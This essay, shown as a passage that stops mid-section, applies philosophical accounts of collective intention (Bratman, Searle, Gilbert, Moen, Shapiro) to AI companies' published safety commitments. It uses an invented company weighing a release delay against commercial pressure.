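# Can organisations hold collective safety intentions, and do these survive commercial pressure?

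## What a published safety commitment is, and what it means to intend something

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish safety commitments, which state which dangers they will test their models for, what protections they will put in place, and when they will hold a model back. They write most of these commitments in the first person plural, as in "we will delay release if safeguards fall short". That sentence expresses an intention, but it is less obvious whose. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a group can intend anything and, if it can, what its intention consists in. The difficulty, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, is that groups do not appear to have minds or brains.

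The "we" might mean the company itself, the people who work there, or a few executives writing in the plural, and companies often don't specify which. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on the future of AI development, Dario Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive, says in the singular that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, then adds in brackets: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Amodei states the belief as his own, and Anthropic is what would stop, but the "we" whose change of belief would trigger this could be either. The difference matters because an intention held by one person can end when that person changes their mind or leaves.

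### Where companies make their commitments

Most of the specific commitments are in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI risks it will test for and what it will do if they appear. Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and describes it as a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

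Companies also make voluntary pledges to governments. At the end of September 2026, six AI firms joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

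A company charter is the founding document that states a company's purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose charter must name a public benefit as well as the pursuit of profit. Amodei's website describes it as dedicated to building AI that is "steerable, interpretable and safe". A charter is harder to change than a policy, because shareholders normally have to vote on the change, but it is also much vaguer. Directors can weigh the charter's purpose when they make decisions, but it does not settle whether they should release a particular model at a particular time.

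### Wishes, predictions and intentions

A safety researcher may wish that every AI company would slow down. People can wish for things they can do nothing about, and a wish leaves open whether they will act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes a view on which even a person's strongest desire may fall short of an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act.

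Predictions are harder to tell apart from intentions, since the same words can express both. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, separated them by the justification a speaker would give. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates this with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". If someone asks why, a student who is predicting failure will offer evidence, such as having failed all the earlier exams, while a student who intends to fail will give a reason to fail, such as wanting to annoy their parents.

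Both kinds of statement can sit side by side in a company's published plans. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The entry, now in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), sets out the goal itself in a paragraph that opens with the words "We will establish" and describes the method. Its stated reason is the need to stay ahead of more sophisticated attackers. A separate paragraph then offers a forecast: "We have moderate confidence that we can achieve this goal." The support for that sentence is evidence, namely a technical path that the company thought likely to work. (It completed the goal in October, ahead of its target date.)

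Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. Many think it does and, like Paul Grice, point out that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. Anthropic's entry is worded much like this and does not sound especially odd, which suggests that people can intend a difficult thing while doubting they will manage it. Belief more clearly does not require intention, since an employee can believe that the company will miss a target without intending it to.

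Anscombe also noted that a statement of intention about the future can turn out false in two ways. The speaker may have lied about having the intention, or may have had it and not carried it out. Abandoning a published commitment does not by itself show that a company lied, though critics often infer this. To show that "we will delay" was a lie, a critic needs evidence of what somebody intended on the day of publication, and so needs a view on whose intention counts.

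### Why intentions resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman's 1992 paper *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives the most developed account of what intentions do for the people who have them. Bratman, a philosopher, argues that people form intentions ahead of time because deliberation takes time and attention, and because they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. An intention meets these needs by settling a question. In Bratman's example, he plans to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening, and then has to decide how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has also planned to meet a friend then, so he must choose between a cab and a bus. Similarly, a company that has really settled on delaying a model stops asking whether to delay. Its staff start asking how long the safeguards will take, and the sales team can no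 longer promise customers the model by spring.

None of this would work if people reconsidered their plans every time something changed. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an "interim report", a judgement about what is desirable given present information, which gives the person no reason to stick to it once the information changes. Bratman thinks this comparison misses the way intentions resist reconsideration. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the box office that the tickets cost more than expected, though they can still afford them. The higher price slightly weakens the case for the theatre, but it does not follow that they should reconsider their choice. Reconsidering takes time and may disrupt other plans that depend on the first, so it can be reasonable to carry on with a plan that one would have dropped on reflection.

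People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider an intention, so most of their resistance to doing so is habit, and Bratman judges these habits by their long-run results. One result is how far other people can rely on you. If you tend to keep lunch appointments even when something mildly better comes up, I will go further out of my way to make them with you. A published safety commitment is valuable to outsiders for the same reason. Regulators, customers and rival companies can plan around it only if the people behind it do not reconsider it whenever it becomes more expensive to keep.

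But Bratman holds that people have to reconsider a plan when it is obvious to them that they would do better to abandon it, even after allowing for the effort of rethinking it. A modest rise in the cost of delay should therefore not make an organisation reconsider its intention to delay, but a very large rise may. He makes an exception for people with a special reason to distrust their own judgement. Executives watching a competitor take their customers may well have such a reason, though they are badly placed to notice it.

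A puzzle that Bratman takes from Gregory Kavka exposes a further weakness. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you truly intend to drink an unpleasant but fairly harmless toxin the following afternoon. Any money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you gain nothing by drinking, whether or not you were paid. Edward McClennen argued that a resolute person would drink anyway, because a policy of sticking to such plans wins the money. Bratman disagrees, because by then drinking is obviously pointless. A company that publishes a safety commitment is in a partly similar position. It gains trust from recruits, customers and officials at once, and any sacrifice comes later, if at all. The parallel is loose, since a delay does some good in itself and a company will want people to believe its next commitment too. Still, if executives adopted a commitment mainly for the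 credit, much of their reason for it has gone by the time keeping it requires a sacrifice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention raises the worry that stable plans may leave people insensitive to new moral reasons, and a company could keep using a weak safety test for the same reason. People also drop plans without ever reconsidering them. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, proposes a separate norm for such cases to supplement Bratman's. Something similar can happen in a growing company when new managers draw up a launch schedule and nobody checks it against a policy from two years before.

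### Running for shelter and dancing

Bratman's theatregoer is one person. For cases involving several people, philosophers often start from an example that John Searle published in 1990, which Ludwig (2007) quotes at length in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. People are sitting in different parts of a park when it starts to rain, and each of them runs to a shelter in the middle. In a second version, the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreography brings them to the same spot. Their movements could be identical in both cases, but only the dancers are doing something together, so acting together must involve more than the sum of what each person does.

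Searle looked for the difference in what the participants intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that each dancer runs as part of something "we" are doing, whereas each person caught in the rain would run whatever the others did. Some philosophers who follow Anscombe doubt that the difference must be an inner one, since they understand intention through action. Ludwig shows that ordinary sentences leave the distinction unclear. "We intend to sing the national anthem" can mean that each of us intends to sing it, or that we intend to sing it together.

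"We intend to delay release" could mean that each employee intends the delay or that they intend it together. The first reading fits badly, because no engineer at a large company can delay a release alone. An employee can intend only a part of it, such as running another round of tests or refusing to sign off on the results. A late release also doesn't prove that anyone delayed it together. Suppose a safety team is still testing, a lawyer is waiting for a contract and an engineer is tracking down a fault. The model comes out two months late, which looks like caution from outside. But when the contract arrives, the lawyer's part in the delay ends and no colleague has grounds for complaint, whereas a dancer who leaves a group dance halfway through lets the others down.

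Philosophers disagree about what the dancers have that the people in the rain lack, and whether a company can have it. Some think there is nothing in a company beyond the views of individuals. Others appeal to interlocking plans, a joint commitment, a group that is an agent in its own right, or the company's accepted procedures.

### Commercial pressure and other reasons for giving up a commitment

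Commercial pressure here means any gain in revenue, funding or competitive position that a company forgoes by keeping a commitment. It need not involve a threat from anyone. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (roughly, how reliably a model does what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures catch up. Amodei presents the training delay as a recent decision to demand a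 higher standard, so it is better evidence of what a company gives up by delaying than of whether it will keep a commitment it made years earlier.

Companies also drop commitments because they learn that the commitments were mistaken. Anthropic's policy once called for testing its models every three months. In October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, the company changed the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of changes that the shorter interval risked rushed, lower-quality tests. In Bratman's example, this is like hearing that the play is bad, whereas commercial pressure is like finding that the tickets are expensive. But a six-month interval is also cheaper, so it helps to ask whether the company would have made the change if keeping the old rule had cost it nothing. Outsiders can rarely be sure of the answer.

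Political pressure is different from commercial pressure. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that cut its testing short because officials wanted faster progress would be giving in to political pressure, even if longer testing would not have lost it any customers. The two overlap when officials have contracts to award.

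### An example company

An invented example shows how these things differ. A company has several hundred employees and a published policy: "We will delay release of any model that crosses our danger threshold until our safeguards are adequate." The chief executive, the head of safety and the head of finance decide on releases by majority vote. Tests show that the company's new model crosses the threshold, because it gives real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. The safeguards block too few of the dangerous requests, and the safety team needs three more months to fix them.

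Then a rival launches an equally capable model. Two of the company's largest customers say they will switch, and a delay that would have cost a few weeks of sales now threatens a fifth of the year's revenue. Only the cost of waiting has changed. The company's model is as dangerous as it was the week before, and no official has asked the company to hurry. The rival's safeguards are good, so nobody can argue that the danger is already present and waiting is pointless.

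Each philosophical account must cover three questions about this company. The first is whether there is a collective intention to delay, beyond what the executives and employees each want. The second is who is entitled to change that intention, since the chief executive may be able to order the release and still wrong the head of safety, or the engineers who took their jobs because of the policy. The third is what pressure must change to end the intention. One bad sales call might end it if changing the chief executive's mind is enough, but the call may achieve nothing by itself if most employees must change their minds or a formal vote is required.

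## The view that a company's commitment is only the views of individuals

On the simplest view, "we will delay release" expresses the intentions of the people in the company, one by one. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton gave the standard statement of this view in 1975. He held that when we credit a group with an attitude, we are indirectly crediting its members with it. If the working class is determined to resist a law, that just means that all or most workers are. Margaret Gilbert, who rejects the view, called it summative because it adds up individual attitudes. Applied to intentions, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition is that a group intends something if and only if all or most of its members intend it. The example company then intends to delay if more than half of its staff intend it to.

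Gilbert argues that this test can both attribute a view to a group that doesn't hold it and miss a view that a group does hold. Suppose every member of a philosophy department believes that eating meat is immoral, but they all keep quiet for fear of what their colleagues will say. It would be odd to say that the department believes it. A more complex version of the view therefore adds that the members must know that most of them share the attitude. Gilbert then imagines two committees with exactly the same members, one dealing with the office dress code and the other with the phone system. All the members think spandex is wrong for the office, and they all know this. The dress code committee can still hold that view while the phone committee has no view on clothes.

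Conversely, a group of politicians may vote under pressure from their constituents for a ban that none of them personally favours, and people will still say that the group supports it. Most theorists side with Gilbert, though Angelo Corlett has defended the simple summative view. But if three executives adopt a safety policy to please officials, and nobody in the company means to delay anything, most critics would say that the company never intended to keep the policy, which is also what the summative view implies.

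### Leaders and fictions

People who ask what a company intends are rarely asking about all its staff. A narrower variant of the view says that a company's commitment expresses only the intentions of the people who run it. *Groups as fictional agents* (Lars Moen, 2023) describes the older form of this variant, in which Thomas Hobbes held that a group can speak only through a representative, either a single ruler or an assembly that decides by majority. Under this variant, the example company intends to delay as long as two of its three executives do.

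Another variant treats talk of a company's intentions as a useful fiction. Such talk may save time, because "the company wants to delay" is shorter than an account of who wants what. It can also lend weight to a decision by presenting it as the act of an institution. And it can help with prediction. Scholars of international relations, for example, model a country as "wanting" to cut its defence budget if it "believes" that a rival will do the same, without supposing that countries have minds.

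Critics reply that courts hold tobacco companies responsible in earnest, which seems to require that the companies really intended something. They add that attributing intentions to companies predicts their behaviour surprisingly well. This proves little, however, because attributing thoughts to a tree can also predict what it does. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which you light a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn and it blossoms, so you can say you tricked it into "thinking it's spring". Responsibility is harder to explain away, though a court may have practical reasons to penalise a company whether or not the company has a mind.

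### Why stop at individuals

The most direct argument for the view is that only individuals have minds. Ludwig, following John Searle, holds that nothing counts as a mental state unless it is conscious or tends to produce something conscious. Hardly anyone thinks a company has experiences, so by this standard it has no intentions either. Philosophers who define mental states by what they do, whatever they are made of, reject this standard. Ludwig also offers a way to understand "we" without a group agent. When "We sang the national anthem" means that we sang it together, it describes one singing of which each of us, and nobody else, was an agent. In the same way, "we delayed the release" can describe one delay with many contributors.

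Another argument rests on a principle Moen adopts from Dennett, that we should credit a system with no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness than we need to explain its behaviour. If three executives' beliefs and preferences, together with their voting rules, fully explain why a model came out late, we don't need to attribute a further intention to the company.

A press release saying that "the company decided" can also hide who made the decision, because it leaves out the person who chose which question to ask. Moen stresses the power of whoever sets the agenda. The chief executive of the example company could ask the other two executives whether to delay the release, or ask whether the model crosses the danger threshold and whether the safeguards fall short, then use the policy to determine the outcome. The same three opinions can lead to a delay with one method and a release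 with the other.

### Moen's case against group agents

The main objection to this view comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group's procedure can commit it to a judgement most of its members reject. They take this to show that some groups are agents in their own right. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, accepts that this can happen. But it happens only if members vote sincerely, and Moen argues that they often have good reason not to.

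His main example is a committee of three deciding whether to give a junior academic a permanent post. They agree that the candidate must be both a good researcher and a good teacher, so they vote on those two questions and let the results determine the decision. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another admires only the research, and the third admires only the teaching. If they all vote honestly, the candidate gets the post by two votes to one on each question, although two of the three members oppose the appointment. But the member who admires only the research can predict this. If that member cares most about the decision, the obvious choice is to vote that the research is poor too, and the candidate is turned down.

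Suppose the committee votes directly on the post instead. If members care most about the decision, they can vote honestly and turn the candidate down again. If they care more about having the committee endorse their views on research and teaching, the candidate gets the post under either rule. So the result depends on what the members care about, not on the voting rule.

Insincere voting can also leave a group with an official belief that none of its members hold. Moen imagines a political party whose three members all know that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, and they vote to deny the science because accepting it would help to commit the party to cuts. Similarly, two executives at the example company could know that the new model crosses the danger threshold but vote that it does not, because they fear losing customers. The policy would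 then require no delay. It is much more informative to say that the two executives misreported their beliefs than to treat the company as a single mind that misread its own test results.

Moen argues that believers in group agents therefore have to explain why members would vote honestly. No voting rule will guarantee it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are at least three possible outcomes, any procedure short of a dictatorship sometimes lets a voter gain by voting dishonestly. Franz Dietrich and List later extended the result to votes on linked questions. List and Pettit suggest building a culture in which colleagues approve of honest votes and disapprove of tactical ones. Moen replies that this would work only if members knew one another's real opinions, wanted one another's approval and disapproved of tactical voting in practice, and that a majority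 that has just got its way by tactical voting is unlikely to disapprove of it.

This is a good reason to distrust any account on which a company's procedures run by themselves, but it is less convincing as a proof that there are no group agents. Moen grants that if members simply preferred to vote honestly, the group would control its own judgements in the way List and Pettit describe. Much then depends on how often people vote honestly, which his invented committees cannot show. An engineer who has to sign a test report may be more reluctant to lie than a committee member choosing between two candidates.

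Moen also differs from Quinton in accepting that a group's judgements are not always the sum of its members' judgements. He attributes such mismatches to what the members want and the rules they face, so he can easily account for Gilbert's politicians, who dislike the ban but would rather vote for it than anger their constituents.

### The business graduates

Searle's best-known example against treating a collective intention as a sum of individual ones concerns a group of business graduates. In Tieffenbach's (2013) retelling in *Invisible-hand explanations*, the graduates have learned from Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand that the best way to help humanity is to pursue their own selfish interests, and each sets out to do so. They have the same ultimate goal and each knows what the others intend, but they are not acting together.

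Searle aimed the example at an account by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. On that account, roughly, people intend to act together if each intends to do their part and they all believe the conditions for success are in place. The graduates seem to meet these conditions, and they meet the complex summative test too, but according to Searle they lack cooperation. He adds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that we can't fix the account by saying that each person intends to do their part in a *shared* activity, because shared activity is what we were trying to explain.

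Suppose everyone at the example company wants it to hold back dangerous models, and everyone believes the best way to achieve this is to look after their own career. Everyone would support the policy in a survey. But nobody would fit their plans around anyone else's, and an engineer who dropped a safety test for a more rewarding project would not have let a colleague down.

If a company's commitment is only the views of individuals, that may not matter for some safety work. Careful coding, for example, might need only enough people who separately want safe releases. This resembles the invisible hand, which Tieffenbach reads as a theory on which people's capacity to act jointly is unnecessary, since the benefits would arise without it. But a three-month delay needs testers, engineers and sales staff to adjust to one another.

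Ludwig's reply is more promising. Suppose you are pushing a car and a stranger comes to help. You now believe the stranger is helping, and you intend to push the car with them, but it is hard to believe you have acquired a new *kind* of intention. Instead, the content of an ordinary intention has changed. Searle thinks a special kind is involved, but he too places it in individual minds. So the example of the graduates does not show that companies have intentions of their own. It does count against Quinton's view, because whether people are acting together depends on how their intentions relate to one another, and a headcount doesn't measure that.

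### When everyone who wrote the policy has gone

*Collectivities without Intention* points out that a group can survive changes in its members. Its policies can too. The example company might still hold back models because of its policy after everybody who wrote or approved the policy has left. If the commitment had only ever been those people's intention, it should have ended when they left.

The individualist can answer that the people who now work at the company have adopted the commitment. A new engineer reads the policy, sees colleagues following it and comes to intend the same thing. The individualist also seems right to conclude that if nobody reads the policy and models are released untested, the company no longer intends to delay releases, even though the policy is still on its website.

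The summative view has more difficulty explaining employees who follow a policy they disagree with. Suppose most of the staff would say, "I would release this model, but our policy is to delay." They intend to comply because it is the company's policy. If that policy is only what most of them intend, then each is deferring to an intention that consists of everyone else's deference. The individualist can avoid this circle by saying that employees defer to a document and to the managers who will enforce it. Moen allows for this by treating a group's procedures as part of the environment in which its members act. But then the document and the managers mostly explain why employees comply, and the employees' own views on safety matter much less than the summative view suggested.

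### How a commitment could end without a decision

On the summative view, a commitment lasts as long as enough individuals hold it. That makes it vulnerable to hiring, as some invented figures show. The example company starts with 300 employees, of whom 240, or 80%, intend that it delay dangerous models. Over two years it hires 600 more. Nobody leaves and nobody changes their mind, but most of the recruits came for the pay or the research, and only 165 of them (27.5%) share the intention. Support is now

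(240 + 165) ÷ 900 = 45%.

Supporters stopped being a majority when the company reached 700 employees, because the 240 original supporters and 110 of the first 400 recruits made up 350 of the 700, exactly half. To keep a majority while tripling in size, the company would have needed more than 35% of its recruits to share the intention.

Departures make this worse. If 100 of the original employees leave, 80 of them supporters, the company has to hire 700 people to reach 900. Even if 35% of them share the intention, support ends up at 45%. On the complex version of the view, the company may stop having the intention sooner, because people in a company of 900 are less likely to know what most of their colleagues think.

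Employees' shares in the company could end the commitment even if the company hired no one. An employee with $400,000 in shares would lose $80,000 if a delay cut the share price by a fifth. If that prospect changes the minds of 90 of the original 240 supporters, support falls to 150 out of 300 staff, which is no longer a majority. The commitment would then end through employees' private decisions, without the company having decided anything.

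If only the leaders' intentions count, the commitment can survive even if staff support falls to 10%, as long as the chief executive and the head of safety still intend to delay. But it then depends on very few people. It ends if the chief executive comes to agree with the head of finance, or if the head of safety resigns and is replaced by someone who does, even if 80% of the staff still support it.

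It would be strange if a published commitment lapsed when the 400th recruit joined and revived a week later because a few supporters joined. Customers and officials who had relied on it would say that the company was bound throughout. The individualist can answer that these customers and officials are thinking of a promise, which binds the people who made it whatever they now intend. But once the people who made the promise have left, the individualist has to explain why it binds anyone still at the company.

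## The view that members share an intention through interlocking plans

On Michael Bratman's account, several people share an intention when each has a plan about what they will all do, each takes account of the others' plans, and the plans fit together. He agrees with the individualists that a shared intention does not belong to a group mind, but on his account, counting the people who each intend something can't show that they share the intention. A company's staff could therefore express more than a majority opinion by saying "We will delay release", even if the company has no mind apart from theirs.

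### What a shared intention does

Bratman first asks what a shared intention does, then looks for a set of individual intentions that would do the same. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, illustrates these functions with the example of cooking dinner with his wife. Their shared intention coordinates their actions, so that one makes part of the meal and the other makes the rest. It also coordinates their planning, so if Shapiro knows that his wife isn't planning to buy the vegetables, he will plan to buy them. Finally, it provides a framework for bargaining. They may disagree about what to cook that night, but they won't start negotiating over the next day's breakfast.

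At the example company, people who shared an intention to delay the release would divide the remaining tests among themselves and plan their own work around their colleagues' results. They might argue about how many dangerous requests the safeguards must block, but not about whether to launch without them. Bratman thinks behaving otherwise would be irrational. A tester who intends that they all delay until the safeguards work, but knowingly ties up the only test machines with another project, is acting against their own plan.

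### Cooking dinner, one condition at a time

If Shapiro intends only to make a side dish and his wife intends only to bake a cake, both can do everything they intend and still have no main course. Each must therefore intend something about the whole meal, such as "I intend that we cook dinner". A company could have the same problem if a tester intended only to report faults and an engineer intended only to fix the faults on a list, because nobody would be committed to making the safeguards work as a whole. Bratman avoids the circularity that Searle warned of by reading "we cook dinner" neutrally, so that it is also true of two neighbours cooking in separate kitchens.

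Two people could both have this intention without cooperating. I could carry mine out by seizing your hands and using them to chop the vegetables. Bratman therefore requires each person to intend that they cook by way of the other's intention as well as their own, and he calls such intentions interlocking. This also rules out a case in Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, in which each of two people intends to get them both to Boston by throwing the other into the boot of a car. An executive who delayed a model's launch by secretly sabotaging the release software would fail the condition too, because the delay would not come about through the staff's intentions.

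People with interlocking intentions can still trick each other about the details. Suppose you plan to deglaze a pan with water and I would rather use wine. I swap the liquids while you look away, so you help to cook dinner, but not in the way you planned. To rule this out, each person must also intend that their sub-plans mesh. A sub-plan is a more detailed plan for carrying out the main one, and two sub-plans mesh if both can succeed. People whose sub-plans conflict must be willing to negotiate, though they may not reach agreement.

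All of this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it and knows that the others do. If ten testers are each determined to hold out for a delay but expect the other nine to give way, they don't share an intention to delay. Bratman's more recent version adds that each person's intention will persist, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does. Two people's intentions to travel to Boston together might depend on each other in this way because the trip would be no fun alone, because each needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they promised each other to go.

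People can meet these conditions for different reasons. Two executives can share an intention to delay a model even if one wants the delay because the model is dangerous and the other because they fear lawsuits. Searle's business graduates don't meet the conditions, because they don't intend their sub-plans to mesh.

Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, accepts most of this but thinks Bratman requires people's sub-plans to mesh too closely. Suppose Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, but Jake misunderstands and starts further round than Sue expects. Their sub-plans don't quite fit, yet they still seem to have painted the house together. A company would need at least as much leeway, since its testers and lawyers will rarely have exactly the same dates in mind.

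### Whether anyone can intend what "we" will do

Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, raised a difficulty for any account built on intentions about what "we" will do. Intending something settles the question, so people can intend only what is theirs to settle. An academic who knows they can't have both a fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year can still apply for both, because other people will decide which they get, but they can't rationally plan on both. Similarly, when a dean asks what a philosophy department of seventeen intends to do about a vacancy, each member may have a preference, but none can individually intend to fill it in a particular way, because that is up to the department.

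Bratman's account seems to ignore this limit. If I intend that we paint the house, I have apparently decided what you will do, but if I still regard your part as up to you, I haven't yet decided that we will paint it. Velleman objected that because both of us are settling the same question, the account needs "more discretion than there is to go around".

Bratman replied that people often intend things that depend on what they can't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of intending to work on a tan at the beach, which is reasonable if you can predict that it will be sunny. Similarly, I may be able to predict that you will join in the painting once you see that I intend us to do it. My intention then helps to settle whether we paint, but through your free choice, and you can reason about me in the same way. Velleman published his objection anyway, with a footnote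 saying he was convinced that Bratman had refuted it.

Some philosophers are uneasy about treating a partner's actions as something merely to predict. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, imagines arranging lunch and a film in town with a friend, knowing that the friend will fill the gap between them by joining a nearby protest. The prediction comes true, but the two do not seem to have shared an intention to join the protest. A manager who leaves a gap in the schedule because bored engineers will fill it with safety tests is doing much the same. Roth adds that before I rely on your intention, I need to know whether it is likely to succeed. That depends partly on whether I will join in, so I would have to predict my own decision before making it. He grants that Bratman's own version is subtler than the one he criticises and avoids this problem.

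Velleman proposes instead that each person intends to act on condition that the others intend the same. Roth objects that such intentions may never lead to the intended action. Two executives who each say "I will vote for a delay if you will" could both keep their word by voting for the release.

Bratman's reply seems good enough for small groups, but it makes shared intentions depend heavily on what people expect of one another. The head of safety at the example company has one of three votes, so they can only intend that the company delay if they can reasonably predict that at least one other executive will vote for a delay. If they can no longer predict this, they can still have a delay as a goal and argue for it, but they can't plan on it.

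### Captains and crews

Bratman developed his account for people of roughly equal power, such as two friends painting a house. Shapiro argues that few large organisations could function like this, because hundreds of people are unlikely to settle their disagreements efficiently unless someone has authority over them.

Shapiro imagines friends who once sailed from New York to Nova Scotia as equals. They failed to coordinate during storms and wasted time deciding whether to stop in Maine because nobody had a strong preference. For their second trip they appoint a captain. Shapiro thinks they still share an intention, even though the crew must fit their plans to the captain's and she need not fit hers to theirs. She needs everyone's sub-plans to mesh as much as before, or she may head for Maine while the crew prepares to dock in Nova Scotia. But she can now make them mesh by giving orders.

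The captain's authority consists of intentions on both sides. She intends the crew to adopt her orders as their own sub-plans, they intend to do so, and everybody knows this. A sailor who ignores an order therefore acts against their own intention to follow her, and is irrational unless they have a good reason to reconsider. Shapiro doesn't claim that the sailor has a *moral* duty to obey, because bank robbers can set up the same arrangement. The main requirement he drops is that people respond to one another as they act, since a crew may take all its cues from the captain.

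Authority can also belong to a position. If the friends agree to obey whoever rented the boat, a new captain can take over without further negotiation. They can also agree that a captain's orders remain in force after she leaves, as an American president's orders do until a successor repeals them. The example company's policy could outlast the executives who adopted it in the same way.

### People who do not care about the goal

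Shapiro thinks that indifferent members, whom he calls alienated, are a more serious problem for Bratman than authority is. In his main example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. Baker scrapes the old paint off Abel's house and Charlie follows with a fresh coat. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is quitting, and Baker replies that he doesn't care because he will get his money anyway. If Baker had intended that they paint the house, he would have picked up a brush, told Abel or tried to change Charlie's mind. He intended only to do his own job. Yet Shapiro says that if Charlie stays and finishes, the two have intentionally painted the house together.

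There are people like Baker in any large company. Shapiro imagines Microsoft hiring Dilbert, the office worker from the comic strip, to program part of an operating system. Dilbert gets his salary whether or not the system works, so he need not intend that it does. But indifferent workers can still intend an outcome if their pay depends on it. If Abel had agreed to pay only once the whole house was painted, both painters would have had to intend that they finish it, even if they hated him. Similarly, a bonus for completed safeguards could lead an engineer who doesn't care about the risk of biological weapons to intend that the team complete them, though a bonus for launching on time would work against that intention.

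Large groups pose a problem for this view even when their members do care. Abel, Baker and Charlie would each be happy to throw a party if at least one of the others helps. None of them is indispensable, so none can settle whether the party happens. Bratman might answer that a party given by two of them would be a different joint activity from one given by all three, and each of them can settle whether all three give it. Shapiro doubts that this works at a company like Microsoft, where most employees have never heard of one another and so can't be influenced by one another's intentions.

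He therefore replaces the shared intention with a shared plan. A large group shares a plan to do something if somebody designed the plan so that the group's members could do it by following the plan, and if most of them accept it. Members accept a plan by committing themselves to doing their own parts and letting others do theirs. They need not know the whole plan, but they must be able to find out what concerns them. The members who accept the plan act together if they intentionally follow their parts, settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and achieve the result by following the plan, and if all of this is common knowledge.

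This makes acting together much less demanding. Shapiro imagines asking his children to pick up their toys, without being confident that they will. Each child does it to please him, while hoping the other won't. He concludes that they have cleaned the room together, although nobody, himself included, intended that they would. By the same reasoning, a company's staff could delay a release together without anyone intending that they do so. Shapiro can explain how hundreds of indifferent people act together, but only by dropping the requirement that they share an intention. On his theory, "we will delay release" may describe only a plan that most of the staff accept.

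Baker's example can also be read another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a physics student whose funding comes from America's effort to win the space race, but who cares only about a career and a mortgage. It treats the student as part of a larger entity but not as committed to what that entity is doing. Baker and Charlie may be like this student, in which case Abel got his house painted by directing two people who were not really acting together. Intuitions will probably differ. But Bratman now claims only that his conditions are *enough* for acting together, and he sets larger groups aside, so Shapiro's examples limit the account more than they refute it. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, notes that Bratman's later work treats institutions differently from small, informal groups.

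### The safety team and the sales staff

Suppose ten people at the example company are working on the safeguards. They see each other every day, each intends that they hold the model back until the safeguards work, and they rearrange their tests when somebody finds a fault. They could easily meet Bratman's conditions. The sales staff comply with the delay without sharing the intention behind it. They have stopped promising the model by spring because their manager told them to, but some never think about the danger, and others hope the executives will abandon the policy.

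Two examples in Roth (2004), *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, help to distinguish these groups. If you and I are travelling alone and you can't drive, I can't coherently say, "We intend to go to Vegas by car, but I will not do the driving." But an American can coherently say that "we" intend to invade Canada and that they personally will do what they can to make the invasion fail. Similarly, a tester who is the only person able to run the last safety test can't sensibly say that "we" intend to finish testing while refusing to run it, because "we" here means the people who share the intention. A salesperson can say, "We intend to delay, but I'm lobbying against it", because they mean the organisation they work for. A published policy could use the word in either sense.

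So there is a collective intention to delay, but it may belong to ten of several hundred people. The three executives may share one as well. The company as a whole has at most a shared plan, provided most of its staff accept the policy.

Bratman's conditions don't give the testers a right to stop the executives from changing course. They don't even prevent one tester from abandoning the others, which Gilbert considers a serious weakness. On Bratman's view, a tester who drops out may be irrational, but wrongs the others only if there is a further moral reason to continue, such as a promise. On Shapiro's theory, the executives can change the plan if the staff have accepted that a majority vote decides releases. That acceptance helps the company carry out a delay, but it also lets the company end one quickly, because staff who intend to follow the executives' decisions are as committed to a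 vote for release as to a vote for delay. A tester who believes the release will endanger lives does have a good reason to reconsider the intention to follow those decisions.

### How doubts about colleagues could end the delay

A shared intention gets some of its stability from the individual plans within it. The testers will not reconsider whether to delay each time a customer complains, for the reasons Bratman gives about plans in general. The rest of its stability comes from mutual reliance, since each tester keeps going partly because the others do. If some give up, others may follow, and a survey of opinions about safety would not detect this vulnerability.

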